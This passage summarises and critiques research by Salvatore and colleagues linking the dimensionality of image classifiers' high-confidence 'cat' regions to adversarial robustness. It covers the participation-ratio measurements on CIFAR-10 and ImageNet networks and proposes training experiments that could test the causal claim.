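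To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise. They compute how each pixel value affects the network's probability for "cat", move the values in the direction that raises it, and clip them to the allowed range. They repeat this until the probability passes 0.9. With a standard network, the resulting image still looks like noise.

They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. One measure is the participation ratio:

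$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second measure, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives only a lower bound for the networks.

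| Images in one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard network's confident images | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks' confident images | About 250 | At least 150 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so by the first measure the standard network's "cat" images vary in almost every possible direction. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes compare the 3,060 with about 20 for photographs, which comes from the other measure. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters.

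#### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples exist because the set of images that a network classifies as "cat" fills nearly all of the space, so every picture of a dog is close to it. They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, and both held. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets were farther from random starting images. None of the networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions.

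Even the most robust networks are far from human perception, with about 25 times the participation ratio of photographs. Most of their samples still look like noise, though a network with 71% robust accuracy produced some recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer. Those classes have participation ratios of only 80 to 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable.

#### Correlation and cause

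These results show a correlation, and the sampling method may account for part of it. The random starting images vary equally in all 3,072 directions. When a network is easy to fool, the samples keep nearly all of that variation, because a tiny change takes the probability past 0.9. Samples for a network that is hard to fool have to move much farther, and they lose more of the variation. The measured dimension would then partly be another measure of how easy the network is to fool, so it could hardly be the cause. Starting from photographs instead of noise would test this. Salvatore and colleagues did so for the distances and found the same pattern, but that does not settle the question for the dimensions.

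The sets may also look smaller for robust networks partly because those networks are less confident and the threshold is fixed at 0.9. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability above 95%, but robust networks typically give them only 60% to 70%, so the threshold leaves out most ordinary photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues base their causal argument on a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance between it and a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The usual attack on CIFAR-10, however, has a squared length of at most about 3. The model explains why high-dimensional sets are closer to images, but it does not show that they are close enough for such a small attack to reach.

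A direct test would reduce the dimension during training and measure robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues say that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they did not try one. The simplest version would use their sampling procedure at each step to generate noise images that the network classifies with high confidence, then train the network to assign them low confidence. Another would penalise the participation ratio of a batch of samples.

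Either method would need gradient steps on the input during training, so it would resemble adversarial training that starts from noise instead of photographs. The network might also learn to reject images that look like noise but still misclassify slightly altered photographs, which a test with AutoAttack could reveal. The causal claim would be much more convincing if robust accuracy rose without any training on attacked photographs.
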